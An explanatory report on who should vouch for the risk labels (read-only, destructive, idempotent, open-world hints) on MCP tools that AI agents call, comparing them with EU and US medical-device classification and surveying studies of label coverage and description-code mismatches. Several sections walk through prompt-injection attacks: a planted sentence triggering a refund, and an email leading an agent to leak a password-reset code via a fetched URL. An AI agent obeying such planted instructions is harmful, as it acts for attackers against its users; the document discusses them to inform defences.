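# Who should certify the risk class of tools that AI agents can call

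## Tools, risk labels and the ways of vouching for them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, mostly by calling tools. A tool is a function that other software offers to the agent, such as one that searches a mailbox, issues a refund or runs code. Many tools carry a label describing how risky they are to call, and the application that runs the agent may use the label to decide whether a person has to approve the call first. The tool's maker writes the label, and the technical standard behind most of these labels doesn't require anyone else to check it.

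Product regulators already use this arrangement. In the European Union, the maker of a medical device determines its risk class and can sell most devices in the lowest class without outside review. Decades of experience with CE marking for products such as bandages and implants can therefore help decide who should certify the risk class of a tool, although that is also partly a software question.

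### What happens in a tool call

These labels mostly belong to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. MCP divides the work between servers and clients. A server, run by either the tool's maker or the user, offers one or more tools. A client, such as ChatGPT, Claude or the code editor VS Code, is the application that connects the agent to servers.

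An online shop's support agent might answer customers' emails with four tools. One looks up an order, one adds a note to it, one issues a refund and one runs code, for example to total a month's returns. PayPal already offers a refund tool through its own MCP server, and Loop, which handles returns for online merchants, has a tool that adds a staff note to a return.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, describes how a model calls a tool. The client first requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, the inputs it accepts and, if the maker has supplied one, its risk label. If a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, for example, the model might pick the refund tool and fill in an order number and an amount. The client passes these to the server, the server runs the maker's code, and the result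 goes back through the client to the model. The client never receives the code during this exchange, so it has only the maker's account of what the tool does.

A person can intervene after the model chooses a tool and before the client sends the request to the server. The specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a call and that the client show the inputs before sending them, but it prescribes no particular interface. If a client asked for approval before every call, staff at a shop that looks up hundreds of orders a day would soon click "approve" without reading. Clients therefore select which calls need approval, and many use the tool's risk label to decide.

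### The four hints

The label consists of up to four true-or-false statements. In the standard, they appear under "annotations", and each has a name ending in "Hint". Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines them. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog pairs each with something a client might do.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value to assume if missing | What a client can do when it is true |
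|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not only additions | true | Warn the user before the call |
| idempotentHint | A repeat call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | true | Treat what comes back as possibly hostile |

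The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. A client that follows the pessimistic defaults assumes that an unlabelled tool can write, destroy and reach the outside world, and that it is unsafe to repeat. Leaving out a hint therefore causes nothing worse than an extra prompt for the user, whereas a wrong hint can be dangerous. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, describes a harmless omission in which an older version of the Python toolkit accepts misspelled hint names and sends them on in a form that clients do not recognise, so a carefully labelled tool arrives with no label.

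Labelling the shop's tools takes a lot of judgement, even with only four boolean hints. The order lookup is read-only. The note tool writes, but it only adds, and two identical calls leave two identical notes. The code tool can do whatever its machine permits, so without a sandbox the cautious value is right for every hint. The refund tool is harder to label because none of the four hints covers moving money. It changes something, and calling it twice may pay the customer twice, but it may not count as destructive. The standard contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and a refund adds a line to a ledger and deletes nothing. A maker who read the definition literally could make a decent case for setting the destructive hint to false, even though the shop loses the money.

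Loop may err in the other direction by marking its note tool destructive, even though a note does not change the state of the return. That label is too severe under the standard's wording. It is easier to defend under Anthropic's criteria for the servers it lists for Claude users, which ask for the destructive hint on tools that modify or delete data. The open-world hint is equally open to interpretation. Nuri, who works on a server for managing Kubernetes computing clusters, sets it to true for the cluster but says this is a judgement call, because OpenAI does not count a private workspace as open-world just because it is hosted elsewhere.

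The read-only hint has by far the most effect of the four. Most of the main clients that Nuri checked in October 2026 used it to skip the prompt. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, by default never asks about read-only tools and always asks about destructive ones. No client that Nuri checked acted on the idempotent hint by default, and three code editors documented no use of any hint. Not all clients follow the pessimistic defaults. VS Code offers a review of open-world results only if the tool's maker has explicitly set the open-world hint to true, and the agent Goose has a mode that lets the model judge a tool with no read-only hint.

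### A refund with the wrong label

Suppose the maker of the refund tool has set its read-only hint to true. This could be fraud, or a programmer may have copied the order lookup's definition and forgotten to change one line. A customer asks for €400 back. The model picks the refund tool, the client reads the hint and sends the call without asking anyone to approve it, and the payment provider pays. With the correct label, the same client would have shown the order number and the amount to a member of staff, who could have refused.

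According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, write actions need confirmation by default, and a tool without the read-only hint counts as one that writes. A tool that writes can therefore avoid this default confirmation only if it is falsely labeled read-only. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a Codex rule that a tool with a destructive label always needs approval, even if it also has a read-only label. This rule helps when a maker's hints contradict each other, but not when both are wrong.

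The missing prompt matters more because the request may not come from an honest customer. As the Model Context Protocol post explains, language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted in an email or web page. A sentence buried in a complaint could trigger the refund, and a human would have noticed this at the prompt.

Correct labels would not remove this problem. The order lookup is read-only, but it can still bring a customer's address and an attacker's text into the same session, where the code tool can send the address wherever the text specifies. Such a session combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.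 Because users mix tools from several makers, the Model Context Protocol post treats risk as a property of the whole session. Any certifier could confirm that a tool does what its label describes, but the shop would still have to consider the risk of using its four tools together.

### What an untrusted hint is worth

The people who designed the hints saw the weakness before they adopted them. According to the Model Context Protocol post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, agreed during the review of the original proposal that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it had no reason to believe. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. As a compromise, the reviewers agreed that the standard would call all of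 these properties hints, that clients would have to treat them as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server, and that each client would decide how much weight to give them. The hints entered the standard in the revision of 26 March 2025. Nuri found the same hints and defaults three revisions later.

The compromise covers how a client should treat a server it does not trust, but not who decides that a server is trusted, or on what evidence. In practice the user usually decides, by installing the server. Both the blog post and Nuri describe installation as the moment of trust, and the post adds that most clients draw no finer distinction afterwards. A company's administrator could decide instead, as could the agent's developer or a platform that lists servers in a directory after some review.

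Trust in a server is weak evidence that its risk labels are correct, whoever decides to trust it. The shop's owner may have good reasons to trust a large payment company with money but none to think that one of its engineers set a particular boolean correctly. The decision can also become outdated. Anthropic's *Connector verification* warns users that the developer of a connector, Anthropic's name for a server that plugs into Claude, can change its tools at any time. An owner who installs a server in March is therefore also vouching, without noticing, for whatever tools it offers in June.

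Under the blog post's proposed test for new annotations, an annotation whose value depends on its being true is really a contract and belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. The read-only hint has trouble passing this test, because a client that skips a prompt for a read-only tool depends on the hint being true. The maintainers recommend using the hints for convenience and relying on hard controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions, for guarantees. The shop, for example, could use a payment account that refuses any refund above €50 without a second approval. A false label would then cost at most €50 each time. Without such a limit, the shop is relying on the label for a guarantee that the label's designers warn it cannot provide.

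### Four jobs inside the word "certify"

A demand that somebody "certify" tools can mean any of four jobs, and different people may do them.

The class rules define what "read-only" or "destructive" covers. For MCP, the standard's maintainers write them through a public proposal process. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, set up a group to study the hints, with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. The group can recommend changes but cannot decide them. Several proposals for new hints were open in October 2026, and none had succeeded. Platforms also write their own rules. OpenAI's *Plugins* reserves the read-only label for tools that have no side effects and are safe to retry, and requires a write label on any action that sends data outside the current boundary, such as an email or a file upload.

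The maker of each tool applies the rules by choosing the tool's risk label values. The maker knows the code better than anyone, but also has an interest in the answer, since a tool that runs without prompts is more pleasant to use.

Checking means comparing a tool's label with what the tool does. This is what most people mean by certification. MCP assigns the job to no one, although the large platforms have begun to do some of it for the tools they list.

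The client is responsible for acting on the label, under settings that people choose. Loop, which marks its tools as destructive, states that confirmation is ultimately the client's responsibility. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrator allow, block or require approval for whole categories of tool, such as read-only tools. For developers who build agents on its platform, Anthropic's *Permission policies* makes approval the default for MCP tools, so that a tool newly added to a server cannot run without someone seeing it, and lets developers switch a trusted server to automatic. Developers can also have Anthropic's own system evaluate each call based on its inputs, the agent's earlier calls and what the user asked for. That system could treat a €5 refund differently from a €5,000 refund, which is impossible with a label fixed to the tool.

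### Terms from product law

In European product law, *self-declaration* means that the maker assigns the class, or states that the product meets the legal requirements, and no outside party reviews the statement before sale. An MCP hint is a self-declaration unless someone has checked it.

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements for its class. The maker of a low-risk product can often do this itself, using its own tests and paperwork, but for riskier products an outside organisation has to examine the documents, the maker's quality system or the product.

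That outside organisation is a *notified body*, which an EU member state designates to assess certain kinds of product before they go on sale. It is independent of the maker, but the maker pays its fees.

*CE marking* consists of the letters "CE", which the maker puts on a product to state that it meets EU requirements. Toys, phone chargers and pacemakers all carry it, so the letters alone do not show that anyone other than the maker has checked the product. On a medical device, a four-digit number beside the letters identifies the notified body, if one was involved in the assessment.

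Medical devices are a useful comparison because EU law assigns each of the four jobs. Legislators wrote the class rules, now in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The maker applies them, starting from its own statement of what the device is for. A notified body checks the result for devices above the lowest class. The class then determines how much scrutiny the device must pass, much as the read-only hint determines whether a call triggers a prompt. Versions of this system have run since the 1990s, so there is a record of how often makers choose the wrong class and how well outside assessors catch the mistakes.

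The comparison is weak in several places. Tools are far more numerous than devices, and one programmer can publish a dozen in an afternoon. They can also change overnight, so if the refund tool's maker replaces its code the day after certification and keeps the same name and label, the certificate describes a program that no longer runs. Many tools are free, so there is no sales revenue to pay an assessor. But tools are easier to test than devices such as hip implants, because an assessor can run the refund tool a thousand times against a test account in a morning.

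## How a product gets its risk class, and who decides

In the European Union, the maker of a medical device determines the device's risk class by applying legal rules to its own description of what the device is for. The classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. The rules are in Annex VIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

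### From a stated purpose to a class

The maker of a phone app that predicts a user's fertile days, for example, first has to state the app's intended purpose. The law takes that purpose from the label, the instructions, the sales material and the maker's clinical evaluation. The app is probably not a medical device if the maker sells it as a diary for recording periods, but the same code is one if the maker sells it for contraception, because the legal definition covers the control of conception. European Commission guidance makes intended purpose the only criterion for software, so it doesn't matter whether the program runs on a phone or a distant server.

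The maker then checks the product against the 22 rules of Annex VIII. Four cover non-invasive devices, four invasive devices, five active devices (those that run on a source of energy), and nine special cases such as contraceptives. Software counts as an active device. According to Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, software that drives another device or influences its use takes that device's class, while independent software gets its own class.

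When several rules fit the same product, the strictest one applies. Rule 11, on software, would probably put the contraception app in class IIa, because the app gives information used to make a decision. Rule 15, on contraceptives, puts it in class IIb, with class III only for contraceptives that are implantable or stay in the body long term. The app therefore belongs in class IIb.

The class then determines the procedure the maker must follow. For a class I device, the maker compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking itself. A notified body has a limited role if the device is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument. From class IIa upward, the maker needs a notified body's certificate before it can sell the device, and the scrutiny increases with the class.

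### How Rule 11 sorts software

Rule 11 decides the class of most independent medical software. In substance, it has six outcomes.

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if a decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, if a decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
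| Monitoring of physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitoring of vital signs whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| All other medical software | I |

Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, writes that virtually no medical device software falls into class I, the last row, under the present wording. Software with a medical purpose almost always gives somebody information for a medical decision, and that alone is enough for class IIa. The class also depends on the harm that a decision may cause, but the wording doesn't mention how likely that harm is, so a maker cannot easily argue for a class below III by showing that errors are rare. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, warns that the rule could further undermine Europe's capacity for innovation.

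### The declaration that avoids its own review

A notified body reviews a product only if the maker declares a class that requires review. Suppose the rules put an app that calculates doses of a blood thinner in class IIb. If the maker declares class IIa, a notified body receives the file and can object that the class is too low. But if the maker declares class I, no notified body receives the file, and nobody outside the company checks the class before sale.

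The same gap exists one step earlier, when a maker decides whether its app is a medical device at all. If it decides the app is not, it has no declaration to sign and no CE marking to apply. National authorities can inspect such products and order corrections, but they have to find them first and usually act after the products are on the market.

Under Article 51 of the MDR, if a maker and its notified body disagree about a device's class, the competent authority of the country where the maker has its registered office decides. If another country designated the notified body, the authority must consult its counterpart there. This procedure applies only when the maker has gone to a notified body, so it does not cover self-declared class I devices. A member state can also ask the Commission to decide the class of a device or group of devices, and the Commission can do this on its own initiative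 after consulting a committee of national authorities.

A disagreement over a single product's risk class can affect many makers. Maxwell (2024), in *Why EU App Makers May Need A Notified Body More Often*, reported that one such dispute in Germany threatened to spread to the EU's device rules as a whole.

### A list of types in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into 16 medical specialties and put each type in class I, II or III by regulation. Elastic bandages are in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III. In 2018 the FDA created a type for contraception software and put it in class II.

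An American maker looks in the FDA's list for the type that matches its product and takes the class given there. If no type matches, the product starts in class III, and the maker can ask the FDA to create a new type with a lower class. A maker who is unsure can pay the agency for a written opinion on how its product should be classified.

Under this system, the maker can't argue about how risky a type is, but it still chooses the type. Most class I types and some class II types are exempt from FDA review before sale, so a maker who matches its product to an exempt type can begin selling it without the agency checking the match. The gap is narrower than in the EU because the maker has to defend a factual claim about what kind of product it has, and a competitor or inspector can compare the product with a published description. The drawback is that somebody has to maintain 1,700 entries and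 add to them as products change.

A list of tool types for AI agents could include an entry such as "returns money to a customer" with a fixed label. The maker of the refund tool would then not have to decide whether a ledger entry is destructive. The FDA's treatment of products that match no listed type resembles MCP's defaults, under which a tool with no hints counts as destructive until its maker labels it.

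### What happened when Dutch assessors classified 56 apps

The MDR took effect in May 2021, replacing the Medical Device Directive (MDD), which had no special rule for software. Before then, the Dutch health ministry asked RIVM, the national public health institute, how the change would affect health apps. For *Apps under the medical devices legislation* (2019), van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues collected 271 apps from the Google and Apple stores and three Dutch websites between November 2017 and February 2018.

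One assessor classified each app and a second checked the result. When the team could not resolve a case, it consulted the Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate. The assessors relied on public descriptions, mostly short ones from websites and app stores, and did not ask makers for more information before assigning a class. They downloaded the free apps that they considered medical devices.

They judged 56 of the 271 apps, or 21%, to be medical devices, and classified these 56 under both sets of rules.

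| Class | Apps under the old rules (MDD) | Apps under the new rules (MDR) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 33 | 9 |
| IIa | 16 | 35 |
| IIb | 6 | 10 |
| III | 1 | 2 |

The number of apps in classes that require a notified body rose from 23 under the old rules to 47 under the new ones. Twenty-four apps left class I and two moved up from class IIa, although the apps themselves had not changed. An app that estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack from cholesterol levels went from class I to IIa. One that calculates the dose of a blood thinner went from class I to IIb. Another, which predicts whether a patient with chronic liver disease will die within three months and so helps decide who gets a donor organ, went from class I to III.

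The assessors themselves seem to have made at least one mistake, although both classify devices professionally. They both looked at a contraception app and put it in class III under both laws, citing the special rule on contraceptives. But that rule reserves class III for contraceptives that are implantable or stay in the body long term, so the app belongs in class IIb. The mistake is on the cautious side, and correcting it would move the app down one class in both columns of the table.

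Many of the hard cases concerned whether an app was a device at all. Software that only stores or passes on data, or merely replaces paper, is not a medical device. An app that looks up a result in a digital table therefore falls outside the law, while one that computes a result with an algorithm may fall under it. The public descriptions often did not show which method an app used. An app that helps prevent sunburn is not a device, because preventing an injury does not count as a medical purpose, although preventing a disease does. To decide whether a complaint such as stress counted as a disease, the assessors used a Dutch list of claims permitted in advertising, and they noted that other countries might decide differently.

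Van Drongelen and colleagues found no CE marking for 36 of the 56 devices, but did find it on four apps that they did not consider devices. The makers of those 36 had not necessarily broken the law. Some apps cost money or required a login code, so the assessors could not look inside them for the mark, and others may not have been meant for Europe.

The assessors had questions about the CE status of 40 apps. They excluded apps they could not check or whose makers they could not contact, and nine whose status as devices was still uncertain, then wrote to 16 makers. Three replied. The maker of a heart rate monitor objected that its app was not a medical device, and the assessors agreed after looking at other store entries for the same app. Another maker had put a CE marking on an app that presents the scores from a questionnaire about urological symptoms. After using published decision trees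 and consulting a lawyer, this maker had concluded that the app was a device because it performs calculations. The assessors disagreed because the calculations left the answers unchanged. The third maker was obtaining the marking.

The study does not measure how often makers choose the wrong class, because it did not compare its classes with the ones makers had declared. The sample was also a snapshot, as the team stopped searching after about 250 apps. The study's best evidence is on the effect of the rules, since when a new rule more than doubles the number of products that need outside review, the people who write the rules have more influence over the amount of checking than any individual maker or assessor. One of the two detailed objections from makers was meant to escape the law and the other to stay under it, which shows that an informed person can disagree with a regulator in either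 direction.

### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the MDR. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) states that the revised classification rules will result in lower classes for certain devices, such as software, reusable surgical instruments and accessories to active implants. The proposal would also change how long certificates last and how notified bodies audit makers.

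The new Rule 11 would cover software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and that serves a medical purpose such as diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. Such software would start in class I and move up if an exception applied, whereas software that informs medical decisions now starts in class IIa. The exceptions depend on how serious the patient's situation is and use terms such as "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing". The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, defines software as informing care when it offers information or options and as driving care when its output guides the next test or treatment.

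Readers disagree about what the proposal would do. The consultancy deGRANDSON predicts in *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1* that the vast majority of medical software would drop to class I and that makers would declare the class themselves. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, thinks the exceptions are so broad that class I would have almost no practical use. COCIR, a European trade association for medical technology, finds the key terms too open to interpretation and proposes simpler wording in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*.

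The Commission's own account supports the prediction of lower classes for some software, but not for deGRANDSON's "vast majority". The Dutch heart attack calculator shows why the number is hard to predict. Heart attacks kill, which suggests a high class, but doctors don't use a ten-year risk score in an emergency, and it might only inform a conversation about diet. A maker could defend class I with one reading of "risk of causing", and a notified body could defend a higher class with another. But if the maker had already chosen class I, a notified body would have no occasion to object. Moving the starting point to class I would therefore mean that more ambiguous products go on sale without anyone examining the maker's reading first. Two independent teams could reclassify the 56 Dutch apps under the proposed wording to give a first estimate of how many would drop to a lower class and how often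 the teams would disagree.

Most of the pressure for simpler rules came from industry. Of the 427 submissions the European Commission received in autumn 2025, companies sent 199, business associations 61, and consumer organisations one. Makers have real grievances about cost and delay, but they also benefit directly when their products get a lower risk class.

The proposal would have the European Medicines Agency help national authorities coordinate their classification decisions. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that national governments broadly welcomed better coordination, though several wanted a simpler procedure to avoid a backlog of cases at EU level.

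None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal and added some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations that sell independent checks, responded that fewer such checks could create new risks for patients. The TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* reports that the Council adopted its own position on 8 December. The June progress report gave early 2027 as the expected time for the full Parliament's vote, after which Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text. Until a new law applies, makers have to follow the present Rule 11.

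### The same tool under two sets of rules

The maker of an MCP tool is in much the same position as the maker of a class I device. A read-only hint can exempt the tool from a prompt, and MCP has no process for checking the hint first. But an outsider can test the hints by running the tool, because they describe what it does, whereas a device's class depends on what its maker intends.

The rules for the hints are less settled than Annex VIII. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which apply to every plugin in the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share, define three of the four hints in more detail than the standard does and require developers to set each of the three explicitly to true or false.

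| Hint | Model Context Protocol | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | True if the tool does not modify its environment | True for retrieval, computation and previews; false for starting stateful jobs, queuing work, sending messages or uploading files |
| destructiveHint | True if changes may be destructive and not only additive | True for potentially destructive or irreversible effects, including cancellations, withdrawn access and irreversible transactions |
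| openWorldHint | True if the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | True for public or open-ended entities and arbitrary destinations; may be false for a bounded private account or workspace |

These definitions lead to different settings for the shop's refund tool. Someone who reads the standard literally can call a refund additive and set the destructive hint to false. Under OpenAI's definition, a refund that the shop cannot take back is an irreversible transaction, so the hint has to be true. If the shop could recover the money, the hint may still have to be true, because OpenAI warns that being able to undo an action does not by itself justify setting it to false. OpenAI's definition is closer to what a shop owner would want to know.

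A maker could therefore honestly label the same tool "true" or "false", depending on whose definition it followed. The client receives only that value, with no field showing which definition the maker used. In device law, a maker and a notified body may disagree about Rule 11, but both know which rule they are interpreting.

In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Hyunje_kim gives an example of how a tool can get the wrong label. OpenAI had rejected the developer's app because at least one hint did not match a tool's behaviour, but the notice did not identify the tool. The developer suspected one that was labelled read-only but created a session on the company's server, to which the agent could then send further actions. All the other tools only fetched and displayed information.

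The mistake is understandable, because a user who opens a session would probably not notice any change, and the company regularly clears the sessions. But the server stores a new record at each call, and under OpenAI's guidelines, starting a stateful workflow counts as a write. Hyunje_kim planned to set all three hints to false, reasoning that the tool writes, only adds records and stays within the company's own system. This correction fits the current guidelines. The original label probably put no user in much danger, but it would have stayed in place if the developer had offered the server outside a directory that checks labels.

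The open-world hint caused more trouble in the same thread. A respondent who used "we" when writing about the review, but stated no affiliation, conceded that the hint "isn't super well-defined" and said it marks effects that someone other than the current user can see. A message on the workplace chat service Slack would be open-world, but an update to the user's own daily digest would not.

That explanation conflicts with OpenAI's written definition in both directions. The guidelines list web search as open-world, even though it has no effect that other people can see. A tool that can post Slack messages only within one private workspace may count as closed, even though colleagues can see the messages. According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs.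 The correct value can therefore change when a customer installs the same code somewhere else.

The definitions differ because people want the hint to guard against two dangers. A tool that brings in text from strangers, such as a web search, can expose the client to hostile instructions, and a tool that can reach strangers, such as a messaging tool, can leak data. A single boolean cannot show which of these applies, and two separate hints would be easier for a maker to fill in and for an assessor to check.

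### Risk that arises between tools

Even exact definitions would leave out the risk of combining tools. Suppose a user gives an agent one tool that searches a mailbox and another that fetches web pages. Both only read, so both can accurately be labeled read-only, and a client may run them without asking the user. Together, however, they supply the whole lethal trifecta. An attacker can send an email that instructs the agent to find a password reset message and then fetch a page from the attacker's site with the reset code in the web address, which delivers the code to the attacker.

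Neither maker has made a mistake. The mailbox tool cannot send anything, and the web tool has no access to the mail.

An assessor could check three facts about each tool: whether it reads private data, whether it brings in untrusted content and whether it can send data out. The client could then treat a session as exposed if its tools together have all three properties, even when no single tool does. A user with 20 tools would need 20 assessments, whereas certifying every possible combination would take more than a million. The client needs the three facts separately, so this approach would fail if the assessor merged them into one overall class such as "low risk".

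The Model Context Protocol post quotes a similar proposal from a reader of Simon Willison's newsletter. Each tool would be labeled with the three facts, and the software running the agent would never allow all three in one sequence of actions exposed to outside content. None of MCP's four existing hints records whether a tool reads private data. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly drafted hints for trust and sensitivity after running into gaps in their own use of MCP.

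Device law also makes the party that combines devices responsible for checking the combination. Under Article 22 of the MDR, a company that packages several CE-marked devices for sale together has to declare that it has verified their compatibility. With tools, an ordinary user often does the combining, by installing one server in March and another in June, and signs no declaration. The client is better placed to check the combination because it has the full list of tools at each call.

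Labels on tools would still be coarse. One mailbox search may return a newsletter and the next a medical result, and only some messages come from strangers. If every mailbox search counted as both private and untrusted, the client would ask for approval so often that users would stop reading the prompts. The group that studies MCP's hints is therefore considering whether servers should also label each response, and whether clients should evaluate some labels while the agent runs. An assessor who examines the mailbox tool before anyone installs it can't examine the emails that arrive later, including an attacker's.

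## How accurate tool labels are

Missing, uninformative and false labels cause different problems. Under the standard's defaults, a missing label only means an extra prompt for the user. A label may also be present but contain nothing the client can use. Only a false label can let a refund go out without anyone seeing it. Researchers have counted the labels on about 100,000 tools but have checked very few of those labels against the tools' code.

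### How many tools carry a label

For the largest count, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) copied the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, on 27 July 2026. Of its 18,688 servers, 9,454 had no internet address, and they excluded these because listing their tools would have meant running strangers' code. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234. Almost half did not respond, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, 98,291 in total.

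One publisher, registered as pipeworx-io, supplied 44,227 of these tools (45%). It set all four hints on every one, so removing its tools changes some of the totals a lot.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without pipeworx-io |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructive hint that applies, because the tool is not read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
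| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column better reflects how makers behave because it doesn't count one publisher's habits 44,227 times. In that column, about half of the tools carry a hint.

The destructive hint appears on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those tools are read-only, and the hint means nothing on a read-only tool. Only 12.9% of all tools can write and carry the hint, including the 3.1% that their makers marked as destructive.

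Repetition is another reason to doubt the labels. Four in ten tools have the same combination of hints (read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open-world), and most of these come from pipeworx-io's template. The combination may well be right, since a publisher with thousands of lookup tools should label them all alike, but the data would look the same if somebody had typed it into the template once and never reconsidered it.

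*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) covered servers that run on the user's own machine. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 active servers distributed through npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Only 195 worked. Of the rest, 150 never completed the opening exchange with the client, 53 needed credentials, and two were no longer available.

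The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints. One server had no tools. Of the other 194, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Developers apparently decide once for a whole server whether to label its tools, although partly labelled servers seem to exist, since an earlier run found four out of 214. Developers who do label their tools can still give them different labels. In the registry census, about three quarters of the servers that had several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of hints.

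The unlabelled share depends heavily on how researchers pick the servers. Afsar tested two samples with the same program and found a share of 41.5% among hand-picked reference and popular servers, 17 points lower than in the random draw. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, leaving 82% without any.

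Neither the census nor the random draw checked whether the labels were accurate. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, Afsar called none with side effects, and both recorded the hints as each server sent them. Both would count a refund tool wrongly marked read-only as labelled. A maker who set every hint to the mildest value without checking the code would do as well in these counts as one who tested each function.

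### Descriptions compared with code

The largest tool-by-tool test of accuracy covers the descriptions that accompany the hints. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They counted a tool's name, inputs and explanatory text as its description, because the model receives all three when selecting a tool.

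Under their definition, a description is inconsistent with the code if it describes different functions from those in the code, or if it leaves out effects the code has on its surroundings. A maker therefore fails the test by promising a function that doesn't exist or by hiding one that does, but not by warning of a side effect that never happens.

The program DCIChecker first finds where the server registers each tool and extracts the description. It then gathers the tool's main function, the helper functions called from it, up to three levels deep, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. Next, it prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice with the description and the code, once to check whether they are consistent and once to check whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, even on the type of inconsistency, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to compare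 the arguments and reach a final answer.

The researchers ask twice because the wording of the question changes the answer. On real tools, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second alone found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. With all three steps, 96.00% of DCIChecker's alarms were right (its precision), and it found 97.46% of the inconsistencies in the sample (its recall).

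The program's recall is probably lower across the full dataset than in the sample used to measure it. People checked 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found eight false alarms and five misses. In the full dataset, however, the program passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If 2.5% of those passed tools were inconsistent, as in the sample, the program missed about 380, and its recall was nearer 83%. Five misses are too few for a firm estimate, but the correction is large enough to matter to anyone relying on such a checker.

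Shi and colleagues found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the total. That total includes 2,170 tools with no description to check. Among tools with a description, the rate was 11.20%, or about 13% after the rough correction for misses. 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the errors, though 35% of servers had at least one inconsistent tool.

Most of the errors concerned what the tool was for. The most common error, at 35.4%, was describing functions that the code lacked or only partly implemented. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools (2.8% of those with a description). These included changing stored data, sending data to outsiders and using a lot of computing power. One tool that was supposed to save generated code to a file also changed the file's permissions. Another, described as converting PDF files locally, uploaded them to an outside service.

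The rate of false hints could be higher or lower than 9.93%, because these figures count false descriptions. One tool in the study was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. A read-only hint on it would still have been true. Another placed orders on a financial exchange without the user approval that its maker had promised, but the maker could still have set the destructive hint correctly. By contrast, DCIChecker would probably not flag the shop's refund tool if it had an accurate description and a false read-only hint.

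In an earlier, coarser study, *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the code of 10,240 servers with the documentation in their repositories and found substantial mismatches in about 13%. They looked for functions that the documentation omitted and deliberately ignored cases where the code did not do what the documentation said. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt this method, it caught 90 of the 197 inconsistencies that people had confirmed in their sample. Li and colleagues also found a case very close to a false read-only label. A server's documentation described read-only access to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, but the code included an undocumented function for changing user information.

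### The closest test of the hints themselves

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing hints with code in *When Neither Side Confirms*, although they mainly studied whether anyone asks a person before a destructive call. They sampled 1,000 repositories from the official registry, the 200 most popular and 800 drawn at random. A program flagged tools that looked destructive, based on the verbs in their names, their labels and their descriptions. Two AI models from different companies then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 of the tools as destructive.

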